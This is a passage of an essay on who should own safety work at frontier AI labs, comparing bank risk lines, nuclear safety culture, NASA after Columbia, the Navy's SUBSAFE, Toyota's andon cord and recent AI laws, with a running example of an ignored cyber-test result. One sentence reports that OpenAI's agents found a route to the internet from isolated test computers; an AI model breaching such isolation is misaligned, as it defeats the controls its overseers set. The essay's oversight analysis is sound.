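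Deming still accepted that some work, such as making complicated integrated circuits, inevitably produces faults that nobody can tolerate, and that a company then has to check everything. For incoming parts, he also gave a rule based on cost. If it costs $1 to inspect a part and $50 to repair the damage when a faulty one gets through, inspecting every part saves money when more than one in fifty is faulty. The rule assumes that inspection doesn't change how many parts are faulty. Offloading would break that assumption, because the supplier might become careless once the customer inspected everything.

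Yahoo went further than Deming advised. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2015 that the company had stopped its engineers from handing finished code to a separate team of testers. New code went straight to the public, and a mistake could bring down a service customers were using. Two senior executives told the magazine that Yahoo now had fewer errors and released software much faster. They said engineers had begun to think differently about problems and had built automatic tests to replace manual checks.

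Yahoo's removal of its testers is the defenders' best example, since it apparently made developers more careful. But the people praising the change were in charge of it, and the article gave no error counts to check their claim against. Any improvement may also have come more from automated tests than from a change in attitude, and Yahoo could have introduced those tests without removing the testers.

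Yahoo's engineers also found out about many of their mistakes quickly, because a crashed web page is hard to miss. Other faults stay hidden. Thieves took data on Yahoo's users in August 2013, before the change, and the company did not disclose the theft until December 2016. A weakness in an AI model that helps criminals break into networks is more like the theft than the crash. Dana might never learn that her change had caused it, so working without a safety team would not give her the feedback Yahoo's engineers had.

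### Three lines of defence in banks

Many banks organise risk control in "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff who make loans and trades and are supposed to manage the risks they take. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which set limits and monitor whether the first line keeps to them. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board. At a frontier lab, Dana's group would be in the first line and the safety team in the second.

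This system is meant to combine a shared duty with specialists and an independent check. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the industry after the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates. Its final report, *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), said the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that responsibilities had blurred, accountability had weakened, and much of the work had become box-ticking. It also found that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

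Each line can give the other two a reason to relax. A lender approves a doubtful loan because the risk department will look at it. The risk department sees that the loan is within the limits and assumes the lender knows the customer. The auditors confirm both filled in the right forms. The bank thinks it has examined the loan three times, but nobody has seriously asked whether the customer can repay it.

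Still, the commission's findings don't show how much of the trouble came from offloading. The commission relied on documents and witnesses and did not measure whether lenders took less care because a risk department existed. In its earlier report on HBOS, a bank rescued in 2008, it described a different weakness. HBOS had given most of the power to its business divisions, and successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and hoped for their next promotion elsewhere in the bank. The lenders might have behaved much the same even if they had never expected the risk department to protect them, because it could not have stopped them.

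The commission wanted to protect the heads of risk, compliance and audit by requiring the bank's non-executive directors to agree to their dismissal, and it did not recommend leaving risk to the lenders. It also wanted to make individual senior managers answerable for particular duties, an idea behind the UK's later Senior Managers Regime.

### When a check does more harm than good

Offloading is a hidden drawback of a check, but the check may still be worth having. A company needs to know whether the checker catches more faults than the builders let through because they take less care.

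Suppose engineers working without a safety team catch 80 per cent of the faults in their own work, so 20 per cent escape. When a safety team checks after them, the engineers catch only 70 per cent, and the team catches half of the remaining 30 per cent, so 15 per cent escape. The engineers check their own work less well because they rely on the team, but the company is still better off because fewer faults escape overall.

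Suppose the safety team is weaker and catches only a quarter of the 30 per cent of faults that the engineers miss. Then 22.5 per cent of all faults escape, compared with 20 per cent if the company had no safety team. The team would have to catch a third of what the engineers miss just to match that 20 per cent. If the team still catches half but the engineers become even less careful, more faults escape than without the team once the engineers catch less than 60 per cent.

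In general, let m be the share of faults that the builders miss when working alone, n the larger share they miss when they expect a check, and c the share of those remaining faults that the checker catches. The share that escapes both is n × (1 − c). The check helps if this is less than m, which means that

c > 1 − m/n

| Builders catch alone | Builders catch when a check follows | Checker must catch more than |
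|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 20% of the rest |
| 80% | 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% |

How good the checker must be depends on how many times more faults the builders miss once they rely on it. Even a small drop in the builders' catch rate, from 99 to 95 per cent, means five times as many misses, and the checker has to catch four fifths of them just to make up for the difference. Very careful engineers therefore have more to lose from offloading than sloppy ones. In the circuit-board experiment, students working alone missed about 15 per cent of the five critical faults, and those who followed the robot missed 34 per cent. By the same formula, the robot had to catch more than 55 per cent of all faults to be worth having, and it caught 95 per cent.

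Adding checkers can eventually make a team less reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan calculated in 2004 what would happen if each additional person made everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. As Cymek and colleagues summarise the result, teams of two or three do better than one person, but reliability then declines, and a large enough team does worse than someone alone. For example, suppose that one person catches 90 per cent of faults and that each additional colleague lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 per cent of that original figure. Two people together catch 94.5 per cent, three catch 94.9, four catch 93.5, and five catch 89.3, slightly fewer than one person.

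These calculations treat all faults alike, but the defenders also complain that a safety team sees only part of the work. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which the team's tests could reveal 80. The other 20 are in places the team doesn't know about, such as Dana's handling of long files. Without a safety team, engineers catch 80 per cent of each kind and miss 16 testable faults and 4 others. With a safety team, they catch 70 per cent of each kind and miss 24 testable faults and 6 others. If the team then catches 15 of the 24, 15 faults escape instead of 20, as before, but the number that the team could never have found rises from 4 to 6.

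With the team in place, 7 fewer testable faults escape, but 2 more escape in its blind spot. If a fault in the blind spot typically does more than three and a half times as much damage as a testable one, the lab is worse off, even though fewer faults escape in total. A lab that reports only how many problems its safety team caught would not notice this.

No frontier lab has published the figures needed for this calculation. A lab could estimate them by planting known faults in models, as Douglass and colleagues did with medicines, and counting how many the engineers and the safety team each catch. It could include a few in parts of the product that the safety team rarely looks at. To find out whether engineers are leaving checks to the safety team, the lab would also have to compare groups that expect a later check with groups that don't. It would have to check both groups' work before release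 so that the experiment didn't endanger anyone.

The calculation also shows the risk of closing a safety team. In the original example, the engineers have got used to catching 70 per cent of faults. If the lab disbands the team, they may not become more careful immediately, and until they do, 30 per cent of faults escape, twice as many as before. Even if they eventually return to the 80 per cent they caught before the lab hired the team, 20 per cent still escape. To do better than they did with the team, they would have to catch more than 85 per cent on their own.

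## What high-hazard industries do with a duty that everyone holds

Nuclear power companies tell every worker that safety is part of the job, and they also employ people whose only job is to check it. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

They wrote that plants reach the highest level of safety only when everyone is dedicated to it, which defenders of a shared duty could cite. But they also wanted managers to write down what each person is responsible for and may decide, then check all the descriptions together for gaps, overlaps and "problems of shared responsibilities". The company that runs a plant is formally responsible for its safety and delegates authority to the plant manager. Large companies also keep internal units that scrutinise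 safety work and report to senior management.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including that all individuals take personal responsibility for safety. NRC staff and the industry finalised a more detailed version in January 2013, which the NRC published in 2014 as *Safety Culture Common Language*. It covers much of what went wrong in Dana's channel. Workers have a personal responsibility to raise safety issues, "including those identified by others", so they must speak up even if a colleague has already posted the problem. They should investigate an abnormal reading before blaming the instrument, whereas Dana's colleagues assumed a scoring bug. Each problem then goes into a system that ranks it by importance and assigns it for resolution.

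For decisions, however, the same guidance requires "single-point accountability", meaning that one person answers for each. The licensed operators on shift may put the plant into a safe condition whenever they are unsure what is happening, and a designated senior operator decides whether a piece of equipment is fit for use. *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), from the industry's own standards body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), includes the same rule and also calls nuclear safety "a collective responsibility" from which nobody is exempt.

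Everyone has to notice and report problems, but only one person has to decide what to do about each, so there is no contradiction. At Dana's lab, any of the sixty readers could enter the result in the tracking system, which would assign it to one engineer. A named manager would decide whether the launch could go ahead, and a reviewer outside that manager's group would check that someone had read the transcripts.

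The decision would stay with the manager, not the reviewer. Under the NRC guidance, senior managers keep ultimate responsibility whatever oversight bodies recommend. This makes it harder for a manager to shift responsibility by saying afterwards that the review board approved. It also lets a manager ignore good advice, but the guidance limits this by requiring managers to establish that an action is safe before going ahead, rather than waiting for somebody to prove it unsafe.

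These documents describe how plants should work, and the IAEA's advisers expected everyone to answer, "But this is what we do already". The 2011 policy statement is not enforceable. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, mocked the commission for officially declaring good safety cultures important without requiring anyone to have one (Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*). He had a point, although the commission does look into culture at troubled plants. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual*, assessors are supposed to judge whether weak safety-culture traits contributed to each failure they examine.

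A nuclear plant can have rules, specialists and a regulator and still come close to disaster. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Investigators identified weaknesses in safety culture as a root cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the plant postpone the inspection that uncovered the damage.

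### NASA before and after Columbia

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that this did not reflect reality.

A piece of insulating foam had hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but the shuttle programme's managers saw no need for them. On the ninth day of the flight, so many engineers came to hear the analysis of the damage that some had to stand in the hallway. The analysis relied on a computer model that nobody had tested on debris near this size; the foam was about 400 times larger than the standard piece in the model's database. The engineers concluded that their limited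 analysis didn't show a danger to the flight, and stressed how uncertain it was.

An hour later, a manager summarised the findings aloud for the team running the mission. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the foam. Most structural engineers at the Johnson Space Center still wanted photographs, but they had given up trying to show, as the managers required, that the pictures were "mandatory".

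The bystander effect explains little of this, because dozens of people noticed the problem, worried about it and worked on it. The engineers who removed a slide requesting photographs may have been holding back in their presentation, but they had already asked and been refused. They had no authority to order the pictures, and they had to prove a danger that only the pictures could have revealed.

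NASA also had safety specialists, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find them involved at every level of the programme. Instead it found that they often accepted serious risks without proper analysis and stayed silent in meetings where they were supposed to provide a check. One reason was that safety staff at the space centres got most of their funds from the programmes they oversaw. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission had told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give its head that authority, and it left this funding unchanged. Congress's auditors criticised the arrangement in 1990, but it was still in place thirteen years later.

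The Columbia accident counts against both sides of the dispute. NASA gave everyone the right to stop work, but engineers couldn't use it in practice, and its separate safety function depended on the people it was checking.

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement). NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick reported in the aviation magazine Flight International that Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

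NASA's current system keeps the main idea. Under rules the agency reissued in 2021, the programme manager runs the project, while separate technical authorities, funded from outside the project, cover engineering, safety, and health. When a decision leaves some risk to people, the relevant technical authority must agree on the technical merits, the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who would bear the risk must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. Anyone who still disagrees can escalate a formal dissent as far as the head of NASA.

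A frontier lab could copy most of this, but it couldn't get consent from everyone it puts at risk, as NASA can from an astronaut. Dana's lab can't ask every hospital whose network a criminal might attack with its model.

In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station empty, because its engineers could not agree that the thrusters were safe enough for the two astronauts who had flown up in it. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, linked the decision to the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts might well have been fine. But managers had asked for proof that the capsule was safe, rather than proof that it was in danger, as they had with Columbia in 2003.

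### Central and dispersed safety work

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, analysed NASA's safety organisation after the Columbia accident. She and her colleagues argued in 2004 that NASA was wrong to place its safety engineers in the quality assurance organisation, which lent them to projects, because this led people to see safety as an audit of finished work. An audit may find a dangerous design, but by then it is expensive to change. Deming made a similar complaint about inspectors.

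Leveson doesn't conclude that spreading safety engineers among a company's projects is enough. Much of her work is about accidents in which every component worked as its designers intended and the danger came from how the components interacted. An engineer who looks after one component is badly placed to see such a danger. Somebody has to study the whole system, with information from every part of it.

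In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson therefore recommends safety staff at several levels. A senior group sets policy and has direct access to decision-makers, while other safety engineers work within projects and take part in design from the start. They should be independent of project management but not of engineering. At Dana's lab, a safety engineer could sit with the coding group and hear on the first day that the model would read long files, but the head of product would have no say in that engineer's pay or promotion.

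OpenAI's July reorganisation follows this advice by bringing safety researchers closer to model training. It is less clear that putting them under an executive who is also responsible for research follows it.

Leveson's group later built a computer simulation of the technical authority that NASA was setting up. In some runs the authority kept its influence for years. In others it started well, then lost credibility and good staff, and the risk of an accident rose quickly. The simulation depended on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave, so its results are a warning about what could happen, not an estimate of how likely it is.

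### Three authorities for a submarine

The submarine USS Thresher sank during deep-diving tests off Cape Cod in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. A seawater pipe probably failed and flooded the engine room, according to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships. Two months later the Navy started a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could go and how it could manoeuvre until it passed the new certification.

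SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Three authorities share the work. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who headed the technical authority, described the programme to Congress after the Columbia accident in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The last column below gives a rough equivalent at Dana's lab.

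| Authority | What it decides | What it cannot do alone | At Dana's lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Cost, schedule, and which of the acceptable designs to build | Relax a safety requirement | The head of product |
| Technical authority | The requirements, and which designs meet them | Run the project or its budget | A senior engineer who decides how many bad runs in 400 are too many |
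| Safety and quality assurance | Whether the submarine and its records comply | Rewrite a requirement so that a submarine passes | A reviewer who confirms that someone read the transcripts |

Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager who wants an exception needs approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that verifies compliance, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted approvingly. NASA's requirements were also clear, but managers could waive them more easily. At Dana's lab, the head of product effectively did all three jobs by letting the launch date stand.

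The Navy also trains its people extensively on the loss of the submarines Thresher and Scorpion, so that safety isn't left to these three authorities. A welder who has studied how a failed pipe may have killed 129 people on Thresher has a reason to care about a joint, even though an inspector will check it later. The inspector will also want evidence that the joint is sound, such as a test result with a name on it.

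Signatures of this kind nearly meet a test set by Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's separate nuclear propulsion programme. In a passage usually traced to his 1961 testimony to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he said that unless you can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible. The sixty people in Dana's channel fail this test, as does a safety committee whose members can each say they deferred to the others.

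Rickover's test is useful only if a company applies it before an accident, because afterwards the company can always find somebody to point to. The Columbia investigators warned against this, writing that many inquiries identify the part that broke and the person closest to it, replace both, and leave the organisation as it was. The test is compatible with their warning as long as the responsible person was named in advance and had the authority to prevent the failure.

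Rickover's own programme, Naval Reactors, offers some support for sharing the duty. Its engineers are responsible for safety as well as the technical requirements, rather than leaving safety to a separate oversight body. The director serves for at least eight years, so a new director can rarely blame problems on someone who has just left. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, the director at the time credited the programme's success to a culture of safety, though he was not a neutral source.

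### What the submarine record proves

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. The only submarine it has lost at sea since then, Scorpion in 1968, was not SUBSAFE-certified.

The comparison flatters the programme a little, because many of the earlier losses were of primitive boats or happened during the Second World War. Between the end of the war and the loss of Thresher, inclusive, the Navy lost three submarines in 18 years, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026. If losses happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of losing one or none when ten are expected is

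e^−10 × (1 + 10) = 0.05%

Luck is therefore a poor explanation. But the Navy also changed its designs, its training and much of its fleet after 1963, so nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without three separate authorities.

The record behind the slogan "no certified submarine lost" also has limits. In 2012 a shipyard worker started a fire that damaged USS Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped the boat. This doesn't count against SUBSAFE, which is about flooding, but a company that copied the programme would be protected only from the hazards on its list. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about three decades, while the records looked good to the Navy's inspectors.

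Naval Reactors' accident-free record also proves less than it seems to. When no accident has happened in n reactor-years, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible accident rate at about 3/n. For 5,500 reactor-years, that is one accident in roughly 1,800 reactor-years. At that rate, a navy with a hundred reactors would average one accident about every 18 years, but could by luck have had none so far. This is a statistical upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

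### Flight decks and Toyota's cord

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who spent time aboard American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, wrote in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking person on the flight deck has both the authority and the obligation to suspend flights at once, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often praise one in public for being right. In a story that researchers often repeat, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Airborne planes went to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day the sailor's commanders commended him at a ceremony.

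This is probably the best case for a shared duty, since sixty people with a right to halt the deck will notice more than one safety officer would. But the right has to come with authority and with leaders who welcome reports. The sailor who lost the tool had authority as well as responsibility, and his commanders rewarded a report that caused them a good deal of trouble and revealed his own mistake. An engineer at a frontier lab who expects to be criticized for a year over a false alarm does not have that support.

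Carriers also have specialists. Crew members wear jerseys coloured by job, and safety staff are among those in white. One officer in the tower controls the deck. Anyone can stop the work, but the crew know who decides when to start it again.

Toyota gives workers on its assembly lines a cord to pull when they see a fault. The first pull sets off a light and a tune, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. In a 1992 case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina of Harvard Business School reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line.

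Two features of the cord would have helped Dana. Pulling it calls a particular person, whereas her message went to sixty people and was assigned to none of them. Work also stops automatically if nobody resolves the problem in time, but at her lab the launch went ahead when nobody responded. A lab could copy both features by sending each odd result to the engineer on duty and delaying the launch if the report is still open two days before it.

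Pulling the andon cord causes little disruption, and workers do it so often that it doesn't take courage. Someone who has already pulled it eleven times that day doesn't feel like a troublemaker for pulling it again. An engineer at an AI lab might stop only one launch in a career, and so gets no practice.

Toyota's history also shows that the cord has limits. It helps workers catch a badly fitted part, but if the part is badly designed, every car can pass through the factory without a fault. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick. In 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal case in the United States, and admitted that it had misled customers about these problems. Executives made that decision, and assembly workers could not use the cord to stop it.

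### Workers who count safety as part of the job

If a shared duty works, people who see safety as part of their own job should do more for it. David Hofmann, Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Gerras tested this among soldiers in US Army transport teams for a 2003 paper. They asked whether activities such as raising safety concerns or helping new colleagues work safely were part of the soldiers' job or something extra. Soldiers who saw these activities as part of the job did more of them.

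The researchers also found that soldiers who had good relationships with their leaders were more likely to see safety as part of their jobs, but only in teams that took safety seriously. An engineer who likes and trusts her manager will presumably try to do what the manager values, and if that is shipping on time, her loyalty won't lead to any safety testing.

In the seizure experiment, by contrast, scores for a general sense of social responsibility did not predict who went for help. A soldier's role may offer more specific guidance, such as which colleague to help and what to report, while a person with only general goodwill has to work that out in the moment. However, the study can't establish that the broader view of the job caused the behaviour, because people who already raise concerns may come to see doing so as part of their job.

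In a 2005 survey of 334 railway track workers, Nick Turner, Nik Chmiel and Melanie Walls found that those under heavier demands were less likely to see improving safety as part of their role. Workers with more control over how they did their jobs were more likely to see it that way, and heavy demands did not have the same effect on them. If the same is true of engineers, staff at a lab that shortens its release cycle may stop counting safety as their job, even if the chief executive tells them it is. Giving them more say over their own schedules could protect against this.

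### What frontier labs share with these industries

Much of this evidence comes from organisations that researchers chose because they were already known for reliability, such as aircraft carriers, naval reactors and Toyota's factories. Less reliable organisations may have had the same written duties and the same right to stop work, as NASA did in 2003.

Nobody assigned these arrangements at random either. The Columbia Board reported that 2.9 per cent of launches failed when the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation independently verified them for the US Air Force, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. But a military customer that pays for independent verification may also choose proven rockets and spend more on everything else.

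Frontier labs have the same shortage of evidence, because the worst AI accidents people fear have not happened and no lab has compared ways of organising safety in a controlled trial. But labs could gather better evidence than submarine builders, because a lab runs thousands of tests a week. It could assign a named owner to half of its odd results and see whether those are explained sooner than the rest, much as Meta did with code reviews.

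AI labs mostly lack a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at American plants and can order a reactor to shut down, so a plant manager who overrules the safety staff still answers to the NRC. Outside assessors now work within OpenAI, but they are there by agreement with the company. Strong oversight isn't guaranteed in the nuclear industry either. In a letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators counted 27 sets of new rules in progress under a presidential order and doubted whether the commission had adequately assessed their combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

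The hazards are different too. Engineers can calculate the pressure on a submarine's hull at a given depth and test whether a pipe will withstand it. No one can write down everything a new model might help a criminal do, so a technical authority at a lab would own a list of requirements it knew to be incomplete. It would need many more people looking for what was missing, which is an argument for the shared duty. Lab procedures also go out of date quickly. A naval reactor's manual can serve a class of ships for decades, whereas Dana's test became inadequate when her group extended the model to long files.

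Some of a lab's hazards do resemble those of a submarine. The computers it uses to test a model's hacking skills should have no route to the internet, and an engineer can list the possible routes and check each one. OpenAI's agents found such a route in July. Under rules like SUBSAFE's, the security team could not have decided on its own to let the tests resume after the crash. A technical authority would first have had to state which barriers must hold, and someone independent would have had to see evidence that they did.

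## Naming an owner for each safety duty

A frontier lab can draw on the views of both the critics and the defenders of a shared safety duty. It can give everyone the duty to notice and report problems, name one person to answer for each part of the safety work and one to answer for the total risk of a release, and have someone independent check the named people's work.

At Dana's lab, this might go as follows. Dana enters her 11 bad runs in a tracking system, which sends them to Ravi, the named owner for cyber testing. Ravi has two days to find someone to read the transcripts. He asks the engineer who fixed the file-handling code last year, and she confirms that the weakness is real. Ravi puts the release on hold. The head of product, who is responsible for the whole release, decides to ship it without support for long files. A reviewer who works for neither Ravi nor the head of product rereads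 some of the transcripts, including a few that looked harmless.

### What each element repairs and costs

Giving every engineer a duty to report faults addresses a concern of those who defend making safety every team's job, because no engineer can then say that noticing faults is the safety team's job. Reporting takes time, and somebody has to sort through the duplicate reports and false alarms.

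Naming an owner for each part answers the critics. Dana's colleagues no longer have to guess who will deal with the transcripts, and if nobody does, Ravi has to explain why. But naming an owner can also discourage other people from helping. An engineer who recognises the fault may see that Ravi has the case and assume he recognises it too. The lab therefore has to tell its staff to add what they know even when a case already has an owner.

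Owners also take holidays and fall ill. Suppose five owners are each away one working day in ten, independently of one another. At least one part of the release then has no owner at work on 41 per cent of days (1 − 0.9^5). If each owner has a named deputy who is away equally often and independently, some part has neither at work on only about 5 per cent of days (1 − 0.99^5). The deputy has to take over the whole duty for the day, because if the two share it, each may leave it to the other.

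The owner of the total risk handles cases like the five teams that each accepted a 2 per cent risk, but can easily become a bottleneck when several releases are due at once.

An independent check makes it harder for Ravi to close an awkward case by writing "scoring bug". Reviews take time and reviewers need access to secrets. Ravi may also be less careful because he knows someone will check his work. The lab can limit this by sampling closed cases without warning and giving Ravi feedback on his own decisions, which reduced offloading in the Berlin experiments.

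### Scapegoats and defensive paperwork

If the owner of a safety duty can't delay a release, others can easily blame them for a decision they didn't control. To prevent this, the lab has to let the owner hold the release, and require anyone who overrules them to sign a written explanation and take responsibility for the decision.

The fear of personal blame has some basis. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, over what they had told investors about the company's security before and after a major hack. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. People who followed the case might reasonably refuse a similar job unless they had a lawyer and could keep a record of every conversation.

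Records help an investigator, but an owner who writes mainly for self-protection may send so many warnings that nobody can tell which ones matter. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people thought more self-critically if they knew before deciding that they would have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who learned this only after committing to a decision tended to defend it.

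This suggests that a lab should name Ravi as the owner before testing begins and ask how he reached his conclusion, even when the release goes well. It also suggests that he shouldn't know beforehand whether his reviewer hopes to launch. If the lab looks at his reasoning only after an accident, he will probably offer excuses.

### Senior managers in British banks

Since March 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name who is responsible for what. It grew out of the work of the parliamentary commission that had criticised the banks' three lines of defence. Regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank keeps a map showing how these statements fit together, and there must be no gaps between them. Two managers may share one of the required responsibilities only in limited cases, such as a job share, and each is then accountable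 for all of it.

The regime also deals with turnover, which has been a problem at OpenAI. A bank must take reasonable steps to give an incoming manager the information the job requires, usually through a handover note, which makes it harder for the new manager to claim that nobody told them about a problem.

Under the regime's duty of responsibility, regulators can hold a named manager liable only if they prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016.

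In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble using them. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Many people had worked on the move, but the regulator could hold Abarca accountable because TSB had already identified him as responsible. His fine came five years after the move, which is a long time for an AI company.

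When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said that it had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to avoid criticising their regulator's rules, and a survey can't measure how many scandals the regime prevented. Regulators have penalised few senior managers, either because managers now take more care or because the cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the government and regulators, apparently responding to complaints about paperwork, proposed reforms that they hoped would eventually halve the regime's burden on firms.

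### One executive for an airline

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every airline to identify an accountable executive, who must have final authority over its operations, control the money and staff they need, and be ultimately responsible for safety. Dana's lab had split these powers and duties among several people. The accountable executive must also appoint managers to look for hazards, monitor whether precautions work, and report back. The airline must define what its other managers and employees are accountable for, so that everyone still has a safety duty.

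At a frontier lab, probably only the chief executive fits the FAA's description, so the lab would find it hard to appoint a powerless scapegoat. But the chief executive also has the most to gain from an early launch, so the lab would still need someone else to check.

Making a senior executive responsible for safety doesn't ensure that bad news reaches that person. Boeing had adopted a safety management system of this kind before the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to have one in 2024. Yet in February of that year, an expert panel working for the FAA found a "disconnect" on safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff.

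### Europe's four responsibilities

For their 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. But a developer may have thousands of employees, and a law that assigns a duty only to the company lets the company decide whether any employee is responsible for it.

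The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than any American AI law. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must define who at every level of the company is responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Code presumes that a large company has done this properly if it assigns four responsibilities as the Code specifies.

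- Oversight goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They pass narrower duties down to the managers of particular products or research areas.
- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, who "must not also be responsible for" those activities.
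- Assurance goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The Code gives ownership of safety duties to the people who build the product, as defenders of a shared duty would want. It also meets critics' demands for named individuals and an independent check. Along with responsibility, companies must give the people they name staff, money, information and computing power.

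The separation between building and monitoring is awkward for OpenAI, which signed the Code, because Mia Glaese now runs both research and safety there. If the company made her responsible for monitoring, it could not rely on the presumption. It could name another executive, or argue that its arrangement meets the commitment another way, since the presumption describes one acceptable arrangement and doesn't forbid others.

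According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations behind the Code took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Regulators therefore have only a few months' experience of asking who owns a risk and whether that person can do anything about it.

### California, New York and a missing sentence

California's SB 53 covers companies that train the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out, but it doesn't require a named owner for anything.

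A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to keep a written promise to appoint an owner. The penalty may also encourage companies to write vaguely, because a commitment worded as "we may consider" is hard to violate.

The law's special whistleblower protections cover an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as someone's death after a company loses control of a model. Ravi clearly qualifies, but Dana, who builds coding tools, may not. If her lab had told all its staff in writing that assessing such risks was part of their job, she would have a better argument that she is covered, though a court might not accept it. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation to the authorities.

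The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance" (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). Legislators then repealed and replaced that text. The new section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires "internal governance practices" in almost the same words as California's law and omits the sentence about senior personnel.

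The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming a first, second and third contact. A company that doesn't file can owe $1,000 for each day of delay. The first contact is responsible for receiving official inquiries, but need not have had any part in releasing a dangerous model that the state asks about.

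In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Whom the company must name | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
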